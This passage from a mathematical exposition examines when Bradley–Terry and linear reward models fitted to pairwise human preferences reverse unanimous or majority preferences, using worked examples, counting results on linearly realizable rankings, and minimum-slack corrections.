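The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies this axiom, which can be proved by swapping two scores. Suppose the best-fitting scores had $r_a<r_b$. If $a$ and $b$ exchange scores, comparisons between other responses are unaffected. The higher score makes a win over any other response $x$ more probable, and the swap gives that score to $a$, which has more wins over $x$ than $b$ does. The same reasoning applies to losses and to direct comparisons between $a$ and $b$. The swap therefore raises the likelihood, so the original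 scores were not the best fit. The proof assumes only that a larger score gap makes a win more likely, so it also covers many other models.

The path example does not meet the axiom's conditions. Responses $a$ and $b$ were never compared, so the first condition becomes $0>0$. Response $c$ beat $a$ twice and was never compared with $b$, so the condition involving $c$ becomes $2<0$. Response $b$ beat $d$ twice and $a$ was never compared with $d$, so the condition involving $d$ becomes $0>2$. The fit can therefore reverse the unanimous preference without violating the axiom.

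Strictly speaking, even the six-pair data do not meet the definition, which requires strict inequalities. Every voter ranks $b$ immediately below $a$, so the two have identical records against $c$ and $d$. The swap proof still works because it allows these ties, and $a$'s three-to-none win over $b$ makes the improvement strict.

To connect the axiom with voters, Noothigattu and colleagues suppose that each voter has their own utilities and answers with some noise. They argue that if every voter's utility is higher for $a$, the count conditions hold with high probability as the number of comparisons grows. This requires an assumption about which pairs receive the additional comparisons, since a hundred times as many labels on the path links would not change the example. They do state such an assumption in their parallel argument about monotonicity, where they take the number of comparisons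 to be uniform across pairs.

Unanimity doesn't require full uniformity. Suppose that, for every other response $x$, the same voters who compare $a$ with $x$ also compare $b$ with $x$, and that at least one voter compares $a$ with $b$. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against each $x$ and wins their direct comparisons, so $a$ scores higher whenever the scores are finite. Comparisons among the remaining responses can be missing or repeated any number of times. In the thirty-voter example, the extra labels on $c$–$d$ would have been harmless by themselves. The violation arose because $a$–$c$ had 30 labels while $b$–$c$ had 3, and $b$–$d$ had 30 while $a$–$d$ had 3.

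### Majorities and unequal counts

Noothigattu and colleagues also apply pairwise majority consistency to the recorded counts, and give a counterexample with three responses. Response $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 3 to 2, and $b$ beats $c$ by 10 to 1. The majority order is $a, b, c$, but with $r_a=0$ the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.316 for $b$ and −1.256 for $c$, so $b$ ranks above $a$.

They explain the failure through monotonicity. Each extra win over $c$ raises $b$'s score until it passes $a$'s. By the win-matching equation, if $b$ has lost to $c$ once, it ties with $a$ at four wins over $c$ and leads from the fifth.

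As Ge and colleagues point out, the counts are unequal, with 11 comparisons for $b$–$c$ and 5 for each of the other pairs. But equal counts would not restore the majority order here, just as they don't in the five-voter example. With the same percentages and equal weights, $b$'s win shares add up to 1.31 and $a$'s to 1.2.

Noothigattu and colleagues also measured how often the failure occurs. They drew the three majority shares at random between one half and one, and the Bradley–Terry fit broke the majority order in 16.6% of cases. When the weights are equal, the total-wins theorem gives the exact rate. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the amounts by which the majorities for $a$ over $b$, $a$ over $c$ and $b$ over $c$ exceed one half. Response $b$ overtakes $a$ if $w>2u+v$, and $c$ overtakes $b$ if $u>2w+v$. Each condition holds in one twelfth of cases, and the two never hold together, so the failure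 rate is one sixth, which agrees with the simulation.

Missing pairs also make it risky to trust agreement between datasets. In another of the paper's examples, $a$ beats $c$ by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In the first, $c$ also beats $b$ by 100 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are never compared. In the second, $b$ also beats $a$ by 100 to 1, and $b$ and $c$ are never compared. Fitting each dataset separately gives $a$ a higher score than $c$ by $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. Fitting them together gives $c$ a higher score than $a$ by about 3.9.

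Noothigattu and colleagues consider this reversal perfectly sensible, and the indirect evidence is much stronger than in the path example. If voters have consistent rankings, and 99% prefer $c$ to $b$ and 99% prefer $b$ to $a$, then at least 98% must prefer $c$ to $a$. In the path example, three links at two thirds each imply nothing about the preference between $a$ and $b$. The fit adds the gaps the same way in both cases.

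### Ranking by wins or by likelihood

Researchers who study sports tournaments have long dealt with players who face different opponents. Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, notes that ranking by wins minus losses has good properties in a round-robin but is open to criticism when comparisons are missing. His main example is the Swiss system, common in chess, where everyone plays the same number of games but not against the same people, so a player with weak opponents can collect points more easily.

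Independence of irrelevant matches requires that the order of two responses not depend on comparisons that involve neither of them. Ranking by wins satisfies this axiom by construction, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not. For example, in the case with twelve labels on each path link and three on $a$–$b$, response $b$ leads $a$ by 0.29. If eight of the twelve labels on $c$–$d$ favoured $c$ instead of $d$, then $a$ would lead $b$ by 0.54.

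The other axiom, self-consistency, compares players with the same number of games. If one player did at least as well as another, against opponents that the method ranks at least as high, the method must not rank that player lower. It must rank that player higher if the results or the opponents were strictly better. Chebotarev and Shamis motivate a closely related condition in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* by observing that a loss to a strong team is more pardonable than a loss to a weak one. They find that many well-known methods that take opponents into account still violate this condition.

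The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies self-consistency whenever its scores are finite, as the win-matching equation shows. Suppose $i$ has at least as many wins as $j$, against opponents that score at least as high as $j$'s opponents, but a lower score. The model then predicts fewer wins for $i$ than for $j$, which contradicts their records.

Csató proves that no ranking method can satisfy both axioms on all incomplete data. In a round-robin, ranking by wins satisfies both. In *Paired comparisons analysis*, González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014) tested several methods against a longer list of properties for general tournaments, and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood was among those that did best. According to Csató, they also consider independence of irrelevant matches undesirable when players have different opponents.

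The case with three labels on each of the four pairs shows the advantage of accounting for opponents' strength. Responses $c$ and $d$ both have three wins in six comparisons, so ranking by wins leaves them tied. But $c$ faced $a$, the strongest response, while $d$ faced $b$, the weakest, and the fit places $c$ above $d$ by 0.36. $c$ also ranks above $d$ when every voter judges all six pairs.

On the original path, in contrast, ranking by wins, by the share of comparisons won, or by likelihood would put $b$ above $a$. So would the least squares method that Csató describes, which chooses scores whose gaps match the average results as closely as possible. Choosing between wins and likelihood therefore does not fix the problem caused by the missing pair.

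The argument from sport also may not carry over to voters. Giving $b$ credit for beating $d$ makes sense if $d$'s win over $c$ shows a strength that would hold against anyone. When voters have different values, $d$'s win shows only that two of these three prefer $d$ to $c$, and they need not be the same two who prefer $b$ to $d$. Correcting for opponents is much better justified when the disagreement in the data is mostly noise.

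### Groups with no comparisons between them

If the comparison graph splits into separate groups, the data do not determine how scores in one group compare with scores in another, because each group has its own arbitrary zero point. Noothigattu and colleagues show that the chain-of-wins condition for finite scores then applies within each group, and they credit earlier work by Zermelo, Ford, and Zhao and Xia. The best-fitting scores are unique, up to one overall added constant, if and only if there is a single group.

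A common convention sets the average score to zero, so that $e^{r_a}$ is the odds that $a$ beats a response of average strength, as *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) explains. This fixes one constant, but if the responses fall into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own undetermined constant.

Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt. When scores are free, the responses to each prompt therefore form at least one group of their own, and a score of 3 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 1 on another. This is harmless if the scores are used only to rank responses to the same prompt, unless those responses fall into several groups.

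The software still returns scores in that case. Suppose three voters all rank four responses $a, b, c, d$, but judge only $a$ against $b$ and $c$ against $d$. An L2 penalty pulls the average score of each compared pair to zero, so $a$ ties with $c$ and $b$ ties with $d$. With $\lambda=1$, $c$ scores 1.29 above $b$, although every voter prefers $b$ to $c$. Training without a penalty also ranks $c$ above $b$ if all scores start at zero, because each label raises one score in a pair and lowers the other by the same amount, which keeps both averages at zero. The labels contain no evidence for ranking $c$ above $b$, so this order comes entirely from the penalty or the starting point.

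A connected graph does not always determine the order either. If $a$ beat $b$ once and $c$ once, and there are no other labels, the graph is connected, but no chain of wins leads from $b$ to $c$ or from $c$ to $b$. This is the undetermined case in Butler and Whelan's classification.

González-Díaz and colleagues describe two unbeaten players who have not played each other. The first has beaten everyone except the second, whose only win is over the weakest player. Because both are unbeaten, the likelihood does not order them, but it seems reasonable to regard the first as stronger. An L2 penalty does put the first player higher, because each additional win raises the score further.

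Joining two separate groups requires at least one comparison between them, and the gap between their scores is finite only if each group wins at least once against the other. If only one pair links them, the fit reproduces that pair's record exactly, for the same reason as on the path. If each group has ten responses, the labels on that one pair determine the offset for all hundred pairs across the groups.

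## Unanimous preferences that no linear reward can express

When each voter judges every pair, a model that can give each alternative any score never reverses a unanimous preference. A linear reward still can, because it cannot express every ranking. If all voters share a ranking it cannot express, no training method can make it satisfy the unanimity axiom.

### One voter and one feature

Suppose a single voter ranks three responses $c, a, b$, and the only feature has the values $x_a=0$, $x_b=1$ and $x_c=3$. With one voter, every preference is unanimous. The rewards are $0$, $\theta$ and $3\theta$, so the log-likelihood of the three comparisons is

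$$\log\sigma(3\theta)+\log\sigma(2\theta)+\log\sigma(-\theta).$$

The slope of the training objective is zero when $3\,\sigma(-3\theta)+2\,\sigma(-2\theta)=\sigma(\theta)$, which gives $\theta\approx 0.73$. The fitted rewards are 0 for $a$, 0.73 for $b$ and 2.20 for $c$. The model therefore gives $b$ a 68% chance of beating $a$, although the only voter prefers $a$.

As in the earlier example of three responses on a line, only the rankings $c, b, a$ and $a, b, c$ are available. Placing $c$ above $a$ requires $\theta>0$ and placing $a$ above $b$ requires $\theta<0$, so no choice of loss function can achieve both. The fitted ranking, $c, b, a$, is already the better of the two, since it reverses one of the voter's preferences while $a, b, c$ reverses two.

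Adding more labels for $a$ over $b$ doesn't help either. If the data contain $k$ labels for $a$ over $b$ and one for each of the other pairs, the slope at $\theta=0$ is $(5-k)/2$. When $k>5$, $\theta$ becomes negative, which moves $a$ above $b$ but drops $c$, the voter's favourite, to last place.

Adding a second feature that is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ and $c$ solves the problem. Weights of 1 on the old feature and 2 on the new one give rewards of 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 3 for $c$, which match the voter's ranking.

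### When features work like free scores

Three responses with two features can have any rewards, up to a shared constant, unless they lie on a line. More generally, $m$ responses are in general position in $d$ dimensions if no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to $d+1$ responses. To give response $i$ a chosen lead $\delta_i$ over response 1, the weights must satisfy

$$\theta\cdot(x_i-x_1)=\delta_i,\qquad i=2,\dots,m.$$

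These are $m-1$ equations in $d$ unknowns. If $m\le d+1$ and the responses are in general position, the equations are independent, so they have a solution for any choice of leads. Nasipuri and colleagues conclude that every profile is then realizable.

Any reward gaps are possible in this case, so the unpenalised Bradley–Terry fit gives the same gaps as free scores would. Every result proved for the tabular model therefore holds here too, including unanimity for complete rankings. With an L2 penalty on $\theta$, the two fits can differ because some gaps need larger weights than others, and the penalised fit can then miss a ranking that the features allow.

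Real reward models have thousands of features but many more responses. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so only the reward gaps within prompts matter, and a prompt with $m_k$ responses has $m_k-1$ independent gaps. A linear reward can set all these gaps freely only if their total number is at most $d$, the number of features. *OR Else* has 2,048 features and 8,000 preference pairs. If each pair belongs to its own prompt, there are 8,000 gaps, and a linear reward on those features cannot set them all independently.

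### How many orders remain

*The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) gives the exact number of rankings that a linear reward can produce. Cover describes it as the number of ways an art judge can rank paintings by weighted averages of their attributes. For each pair of responses, the weights that give both the same reward form a boundary in the space of possible weights. These boundaries divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking.

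Adding a response to $m$ existing ones adds $m$ boundaries. Each of them splits $Q(m,d-1)$ regions in two, where $Q(m,d)$ is the number of rankings available for $m$ responses in general position with $d$ features. Hence

$$Q(m+1,d)=Q(m,d)+m\,Q(m,d-1),\qquad Q(2,d)=Q(m,1)=2.$$

| Responses | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
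| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 3,628,800 |

For a fixed number of features, the count grows in proportion to $m^{2(d-1)}$, consistent with the upper bound of $m^{O(d)}$ that Ge and colleagues cite. The total number of rankings, $m!$, grows faster than any power of $m$.

The available share falls quickly once $m$ exceeds $d+1$. Cover shows that it equals the probability of getting at most $d-1$ tails in $m-2$ coin flips, where the coins land heads with probabilities $1/3, 1/4, \dots, 1/m$. On average, most flips land tails. For a thousand responses, more than half of all rankings are available with 993 features, but fewer than one in ten thousand are available with 980.

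For separate pairs of responses, we count label patterns rather than rankings. Cover quotes an older formula for the number of ways a plane through the origin can divide a set of points. Applied to the feature differences within pairs, it implies that a linear reward can reproduce exactly half of all label patterns when there are $2d$ pairs. With 8,000 pairs and 2,048 features, the share is practically zero.

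These figures weight all rankings or label patterns equally, but real preferences are not equally likely. If the features capture most of what people care about, the rankings people hold will tend to be ones a linear reward can express. The counts therefore show where the guarantee stops holding, but they don't measure how often unanimous preferences are unrealizable in practice.

The positions of the responses in feature space determine which rankings a linear reward cannot express. Cover compares four points at the corners of a quadrilateral with a triangle with a fourth point inside it. Both arrangements allow 12 of the 24 rankings. Any corner of the quadrilateral can come first, but the point inside the triangle can never come first or last, because its features, and therefore its reward, are a weighted average of the corners'. For the same reason, if the only feature is length, no linear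 reward can put a medium-length answer above both a short and a long one, even if every voter likes it best.

Ge and colleagues give a majority version with seven responses and three features. Six responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the seventh, $a^*$, has 1/4 on all three. Three voters each rank a different response first and $a^*$ second, so $a^*$ beats every other response by majority. But its reward is $(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)/4$, and one of the other six always has a higher reward, equal to the largest absolute value among the weights. Each voter's own ranking is realizable, so a linear reward can satisfy all the unanimous preferences, but not all the majority ones.

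### A test for realizability

A computer can check whether a set of preferences is realizable by looking for weights $\theta$ that satisfy $\theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)\ge 1$ whenever the voters prefer $a$ to $b$. Ge and colleagues note that this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Any positive number would work in place of the 1, because scaling up $\theta$ scales up every difference in reward.

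When no such weights exist, Nasipuri and colleagues' test provides a proof. The preferences are realizable unless there are weights $\mu_{ab}\ge 0$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_{(a,b)}\mu_{ab}\,(x_a-x_b)=0,$$

where the sum covers every pair in which $a$ should score higher than $b$. It is easy to see why such a combination rules out every $\theta$. If all the products $\theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)$ were positive, their weighted sum would be positive too, but the equation makes it zero. The converse, that a combination always exists when no $\theta$ works, is Gordan's theorem.

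In the one-feature example, the voter's preferences give the differences $x_c-x_a=3$, $x_c-x_b=2$ and $x_a-x_b=-1$. One copy of the first and three copies of the last add up to zero, so the preferences are unrealizable. Collecting the terms for each response gives

$$x_c+2x_a-3x_b=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_b=\tfrac13x_c+\tfrac23x_a.$$

The feature value of response $b$ is a weighted average of those of two responses that the voter prefers to it, so a linear reward cannot give $b$ a lower reward than both. With the second feature added, the feature differences become $(3,-1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, and no weighted average of them is zero.

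A proof of this kind never needs to combine more than $d+1$ preferences, so an engineer can identify a small set of judgements that the features cannot reconcile. Nasipuri and colleagues also show that, for responses in general position, the combination must still involve at least $d+2$ responses after like terms are collected. This is another way to derive the $d+1$ condition.

They apply the test to majority preferences as well as unanimous ones, so a linear reward may still satisfy unanimity when the test fails, as in the seven-response example. Checking unanimity alone requires summing over only the unanimous pairs.

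### Adding a correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues' hybrid reward, $r(a)=\theta\cdot x_a+\varepsilon_a$, is a linear reward when every correction $\varepsilon_a$ is zero and a table of free scores when $\theta=0$. The statisticians Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) had already fit this form to comparisons of items such as sports teams or universities in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, where $\varepsilon_a$ is the part of an item's strength that its features do not explain.

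The split between the two parts is not unique without a further condition, because raising $\theta$ by 1 and lowering each correction by the response's feature value changes no reward. Fan and colleagues therefore require the corrections to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature. A later paper, *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024), instead assumes that at most $k$ items need a correction, which makes the split unique if there are at least $2k+d+1$ items. With one feature and one correction, that means four items. The three items $a$, $b$ and $c$ are too few, because correcting any one of them could produce the voter's ranking. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) extends this work to many features, only some of which affect the results.

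The 2024 paper also includes a statistical test of whether the features fully explain the scores. This is a stricter requirement than realizability, because a linear reward may predict the wrong win rates and still order every unanimous pair correctly.

### The least correction that satisfies the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues look for the smallest corrections that make the hybrid reward satisfy both axioms. They call the corrections slack. Their minimum-slack program is

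$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\sum_a|\varepsilon_a|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)+\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_b\ge\eta$$

for every required pair, with each weight between −1 and 1. The margin $\eta>0$ is the smallest acceptable lead. The limits on the weights matter because, for realizable preferences, a large enough $\theta$ could meet any margin with no slack.

The required pairs are the unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method orders responses by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, for the same reason that reducing votes to majority labels preserves unanimity when scores can be set freely. It also keeps every majority preference for a response that beats all the others, because nothing beats that response and so it comes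 first in the order.

With $\eta=1$, the program's solution for the one-feature example is $\theta=1/3$ and a single correction of $-4/3$ for $b$. The rewards are then 1 for $c$, 0 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, which matches the voter's ranking. For other margins $\eta$ up to 3, the size of the correction is $4\eta/3$.

The total slack is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. We can show this by setting $\theta=0$ and spacing the responses $\eta$ apart around zero, in any order that respects the required pairs. For three responses the bound is $2\eta$. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the total stays below a fixed constant if $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$. But this is little evidence that the preferences are close to linear, because a smaller margin reduces the slack without changing which preferences the features can express.

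Positive slack doesn't prove that the preferences are unrealizable either. Let $\kappa$ be the largest margin that weights between −1 and 1 can achieve on all required pairs without corrections. For realizable preferences, $\kappa$ is positive, and the slack is zero exactly when $\eta\le\kappa$. Adding the second feature to the example gives $\kappa=1/2$, which weights of 1/2 and 1 achieve. Those weights put all three responses in the right order, but with $\eta=1$ the program still returns a total slack of 2/3.

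The same effect can make the total slack large. Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half the maximum slack by placing the responses so close together that no permitted weights can separate any pair by more than $\eta/2$. If there are at most $d+1$ responses in general position, a linear reward can still realize these rankings. Zero slack proves that a linear reward can satisfy the required preferences, but positive slack leaves the question open, and settling it requires a test such as the one based on Gordan's theorem.

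### Rewards for unseen responses

Suppose the chatbot produces a new response $b'$ that is almost identical to $b$, with a feature value of 1.01. It has no correction, so with $\theta=1/3$ its reward is about 0.34. This is higher than $a$'s reward of 0, even though $b$'s reward is −1. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, can reuse their corrections in forecasts because the same items return with new features, as a team does each season.

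The linear part can rank responses badly even when the corrections are as small as possible. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, the feature values are −3, −2, −1 and 60 for $c_1$ to $c_4$, and a single voter ranks them $c_3, c_2, c_4, c_1$. With $\eta=1$, the minimum-slack program gives $\theta\approx-0.016$ and a total slack of 3.03. The linear part alone ranks the responses $c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4$, which reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences, while any positive $\theta$ would reverse only two.

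Their penalised program therefore adds a cost for pairs that the linear part gets wrong:

$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\;\sum_a|\varepsilon_a|+\lambda\sum_{(a,b)}\max\bigl(0,\;\eta-\theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)\bigr),$$

with the same constraints as before. With $\eta=1$, the added term is the hinge loss on the linear reward, with one label per required pair. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the linear part and can increase the slack, but only up to $(\eta+\Delta\sqrt d)\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the features of a required pair. No permitted $\theta$ can put a pair in the wrong order by more than $\Delta\sqrt d$, so spacing the corrections $\eta+\Delta\sqrt d$ apart is always enough.

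In the one-feature example with $\eta=1$, any $\lambda$ above 1 moves $\theta$ from 1/3 to 1/2 and raises the slack from 4/3 to 3/2. The linear part still ranks $b$ above $a$, as it does for every positive $\theta$.

The penalty also measures the size of each shortfall instead of counting reversals. Nasipuri and colleagues report that with $\lambda=30$ their four-response example yields $\theta=0.0158$ and only two reversals, but the program they define does not give this result. Both terms of its objective are smallest at $\theta=-1/62\approx-0.016$, so every $\lambda$ leads to the same four reversals. The response with feature value 60 dominates the penalty because it is so far from the others that its shortfalls change fastest with $\theta$.

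An exact version of the program counts the pairs whose gap is below $\eta$. In this example it reaches two reversals only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 30.5, and the total slack is then 64. Nasipuri and colleagues replace the count with shortfalls because the exact version is too hard to solve efficiently. In their experiments, the linear part of the penalised program reversed fewer required pairs overall than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. But the penalty treats unanimous and majority pairs alike, so it can violate a unanimous preference to satisfy several majority ones.

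## Linear rewards that could respect unanimity but are fitted otherwise

Corrections for individual responses deal with preferences that no linear reward can express. But the Bradley–Terry fit can also reverse a unanimous preference when some weights would respect it and every voter has judged every pair. This happens because the best weights satisfy a looser condition than the best scores fitted separately for each response.

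### Matching wins feature by feature

With free scores, the fit can adjust each response separately until its predicted wins equal its actual wins. A linear reward has no such separate adjustments. Changing the weight $\theta_j$ moves the reward of every response $a$ in proportion to $x_{aj}$, its value on feature $j$. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \theta_j}=\sum_a x_{aj}\,\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial r_a}=\sum_a x_{aj}\,\bigl(W_a-\hat W_a\bigr),\qquad \hat W_a=\sum_{b\neq a}N_{ab}\,\sigma(r_a-r_b),$$

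where $W_a$ is the number of comparisons that $a$ won and $\hat W_a$ is the number that the model predicts. At the best weights all $d$ slopes are zero, so

$$\sum_a x_{aj}\,W_a=\sum_a x_{aj}\,\hat W_a,\qquad j=1,\dots,d.$$

The fit therefore matches predicted wins to actual wins only in one weighted total per feature. A response can have far more predicted wins than actual ones, as long as errors on other responses cancel the difference in every total.

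The errors $W_a-\hat W_a$ also add up to zero, because actual and predicted wins both add up to the number of comparisons. That makes $d+1$ equations for $m$ errors. If $m\le d+1$ and the responses are in general position, every error must be zero, as with free scores. With more responses, the errors can be nonzero. The unanimity proof for free scores relied on rewards rising with total wins, which is no longer guaranteed.

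### Five responses and two features

Suppose ten voters rank five responses. Nine of them weight the two features by $(1, 0.5)$ and the tenth by $(-1, 0.5)$.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to each of the nine | Value to the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| F | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Nine voters rank the responses F, B, A, E, O, and the tenth ranks them E, O, A, B, F. The only preference all ten share is E over O. Every voter judges all ten pairs.

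The best weights are about $\theta=(0.022,-0.345)$, which give rewards of 0 for O, −0.345 for E, 0.022 for A, 0.044 for B and 2.21 for F. The model predicts that O beats E 59% of the time, although no voter prefers O to E.

The next table gives the wins per voter. Its last column multiplies each error by the response's value on feature 1.

| Response | Actual wins | Predicted wins | Error | Error × feature 1 |
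|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.3 | 1.67 | −1.37 | 0 |
| E | 1.3 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2.0 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| B | 2.8 | 1.72 | 1.08 | 2.17 |
| F | 3.6 | 3.62 | −0.02 | −2.48 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both matching conditions hold. Only E has a nonzero value on feature 2, so its predicted wins must equal its actual wins. On feature 1, the weighted total is 367.6 for both actual and predicted wins. F's predicted wins exceed its actual wins by only 0.025, but its value of 100 on feature 1 makes that enough to cancel the large shortfalls in predicted wins for A and B. O has more than five times as many predicted wins as actual ones, but this error affects neither condition because both of O's features are zero.

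F also explains why E ends up below O. Nine voters in ten prefer F to any other response, so F's reward has to be about $\ln 9\approx 2.20$ higher than the others'. Since F is about 100 units from the others on feature 1, the weight on that feature has to be about 0.022. A and B then get almost the same reward as O, although nine voters in ten prefer each of them to O.

If the weight on feature 2 were zero, E would have the same reward as O. The model would then predict 0.50 wins for E against O, 0.49 against A, 0.49 against B and 0.10 against F, or 1.58 in total. The actual figures are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, or 1.3 in total. E's predicted total is too high, so the fit lowers the weight on feature 2 until the total falls to 1.3. O's predicted total is too high for the same reason, but O's reward is zero whatever the weights are.

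Free scores would avoid the problem because they rank responses by total wins. The order would be F, B, A, E, O, with E about 1.5 above O. Removing F while keeping the same voters also puts E ahead, since the best weights are then about $(2.10, 1.42)$ and E leads O by 1.42. If F stays, lowering its value on feature 1 shrinks O's lead, and E and O tie when that value is about 10. F therefore determines whether E or O gets the higher reward, even though no comparison involving F bears on which of them is better.

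Rescaling the features would not solve this, because dividing feature 1 by 100 makes its best weight 100 times larger and leaves every reward the same.

### A small difference in loss

A linear reward with the nine voters' weights, $(1, 0.5)$, would satisfy the unanimous preference and match the majority's preference on every pair. The fitted reward violates both axioms, even though this linear reward satisfies both.

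These weights have a loss of about 422 over the hundred comparisons, because they make the model almost certain that F wins, but the tenth voter disagrees four times. Shrinking them to $(0.022, 0.011)$ keeps the order unchanged and reduces the loss to 54.0. The best fit reverses E and O, and its loss of 53.5 is less than 1% lower. For comparison, the loss is 69.3 when all rewards are equal. A developer who looked only at the loss would therefore be unlikely to notice the reversal.

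This also suggests a simple repair, in which the developer keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but considers only weights that put E above O by a small margin. In this example, that constraint would raise the loss by less than 1%. The developer would need to know which preferences are unanimous, and that may not be clear from sparse labels.

### Two responses per prompt

F is an extreme outlier among responses to a single prompt, but the same failure can occur when each prompt has only two responses. The matching conditions sum errors over the whole dataset, so errors on one prompt can cancel errors on another. Suppose the same ten voters judge four prompts, and the features of the two responses differ as follows:

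| Prompt | Feature difference | Actual share for the first response | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | (100, 0) | 90% | 91% |

The best weights are about $(0.023, -0.390)$. On prompt 1, every voter prefers the first response, but it scores 0.39 lower than the second. Prompt 4 keeps the weight on feature 1 small, so fitting the 90% majorities on prompts 2 and 3 requires a negative weight on feature 2. Together, those two prompts outweigh the unanimous vote on prompt 1.

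Here, every voter has judged every available pair, and free scores would put all four pairs in the right order. So would a linear reward with weights $(1, 0.5)$. A developer looking at prompt 1 alone would see ten consistent labels and have no reason to expect a mistake.

### A theorem for other convex losses

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting linear rewards can violate both unanimity and majority consistency under the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide range of other penalties $\ell(r_b-r_a)$, where the voter prefers $a$ to $b$. Their theorem requires $\ell$ to fall below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and to be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex (convex with no straight segments in its graph). The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet these conditions.

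The theorem excludes penalties such as $\max(0,t)$ that are never below their value at zero. Giving every response the same reward minimises such a penalty, so minimising it does not determine a ranking.

The proof begins with three core responses at $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. A fraction $p>1/2$ of voters rank them $a, b, c$ and the rest rank them $c, b, a$. These three responses do not lie on a line, so with two features the fit behaves as if the scores were free. With $r_c=0$, the loss per voter is

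$$g(r_a-r_b)+g(r_a)+g(r_b),\qquad g(t)=p\,\ell(-t)+(1-p)\,\ell(t).$$

Because $g$ is convex, moving $r_b$ halfway between $r_a$ and $r_c$ never increases this loss. The weights are $\theta_1=r_a-r_b$ and $\theta_2=2r_b-r_a$, so this move makes $\theta_2$ zero.

For the Bradley–Terry loss with $p=2/3$, response $a$ has 4/3 wins per voter. Setting $r_b=u$ and $r_a=2u$ gives $\sigma(u)+\sigma(2u)=4/3$, so $u\approx 0.468$ and the best weights are about $(0.468, 0)$. With the same $p$, the best weights are $(0.23, 0)$ for the exponential loss $e^t$ and $(0.22, 0)$ for the squared loss $(1+t)^2$. The argument works for the hinge loss only with a larger majority, such as $p=3/4$, which gives $(1, 0)$.

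Ge and colleagues then add a nearby copy of each core response:

$$a'=(2-\varepsilon,\,1),\qquad b'=(1-\varepsilon,\,1),\qquad c'=(-\varepsilon,\,\delta\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. The larger group now ranks the six responses $a, a', b, b', c', c$ and the smaller group ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. All voters prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the two groups have different reasons. Compared with $c$, response $c'$ has slightly less of feature 1, which appeals to the smaller group, and slightly more of feature 2, which appeals to the larger group.

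The fit to the core responses reflects neither reason. Its weight on feature 1 is positive, following the larger group, and its weight on feature 2 is zero. Under these weights, $c'$ has a reward of $-0.468\,\varepsilon$, below $c$'s reward of zero.

This calculation used weights fitted to three responses, so Ge and colleagues still have to show that adding the copies does not change them much. Suppose first that $\varepsilon=0$, so each copy has the same features as its original. Each core comparison then appears four times, and each of the three comparisons between an original and its copy contributes a constant:

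$$\text{loss on six responses}=4\times\text{loss on the core}+3\,\ell(0).$$

Multiplying a loss by four and adding a constant does not change where its minimum lies, so the best weights are still those of the core.

When $\varepsilon$ increases slightly from zero, the loss changes continuously. The weights cannot grow without limit, because the two groups disagree about the core responses and very large gaps would produce a very large loss for one group or the other. Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result on how optima respond to small changes, then implies that the best weights stay close to the core weights. For small enough $\varepsilon$, $c$ still scores above $c'$. This violates both unanimity and, because the larger group's ranking is realizable, majority consistency.

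The proof separately handles the unusual case where the penalty is lower when the rewards contradict the voter than when they tie. In this case, the proof needs only one voter and two responses with independent features, because the fit reverses the voter's preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four responses are enough, because only one of the core responses needs a copy. With $a$, $b$, $c$ and $c'$ and $p=2/3$, the best Bradley–Terry weights are close to $(0.36, 0.16)$, and $c'$ again scores below $c$. Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to disagreement, which limits the size of the weights.

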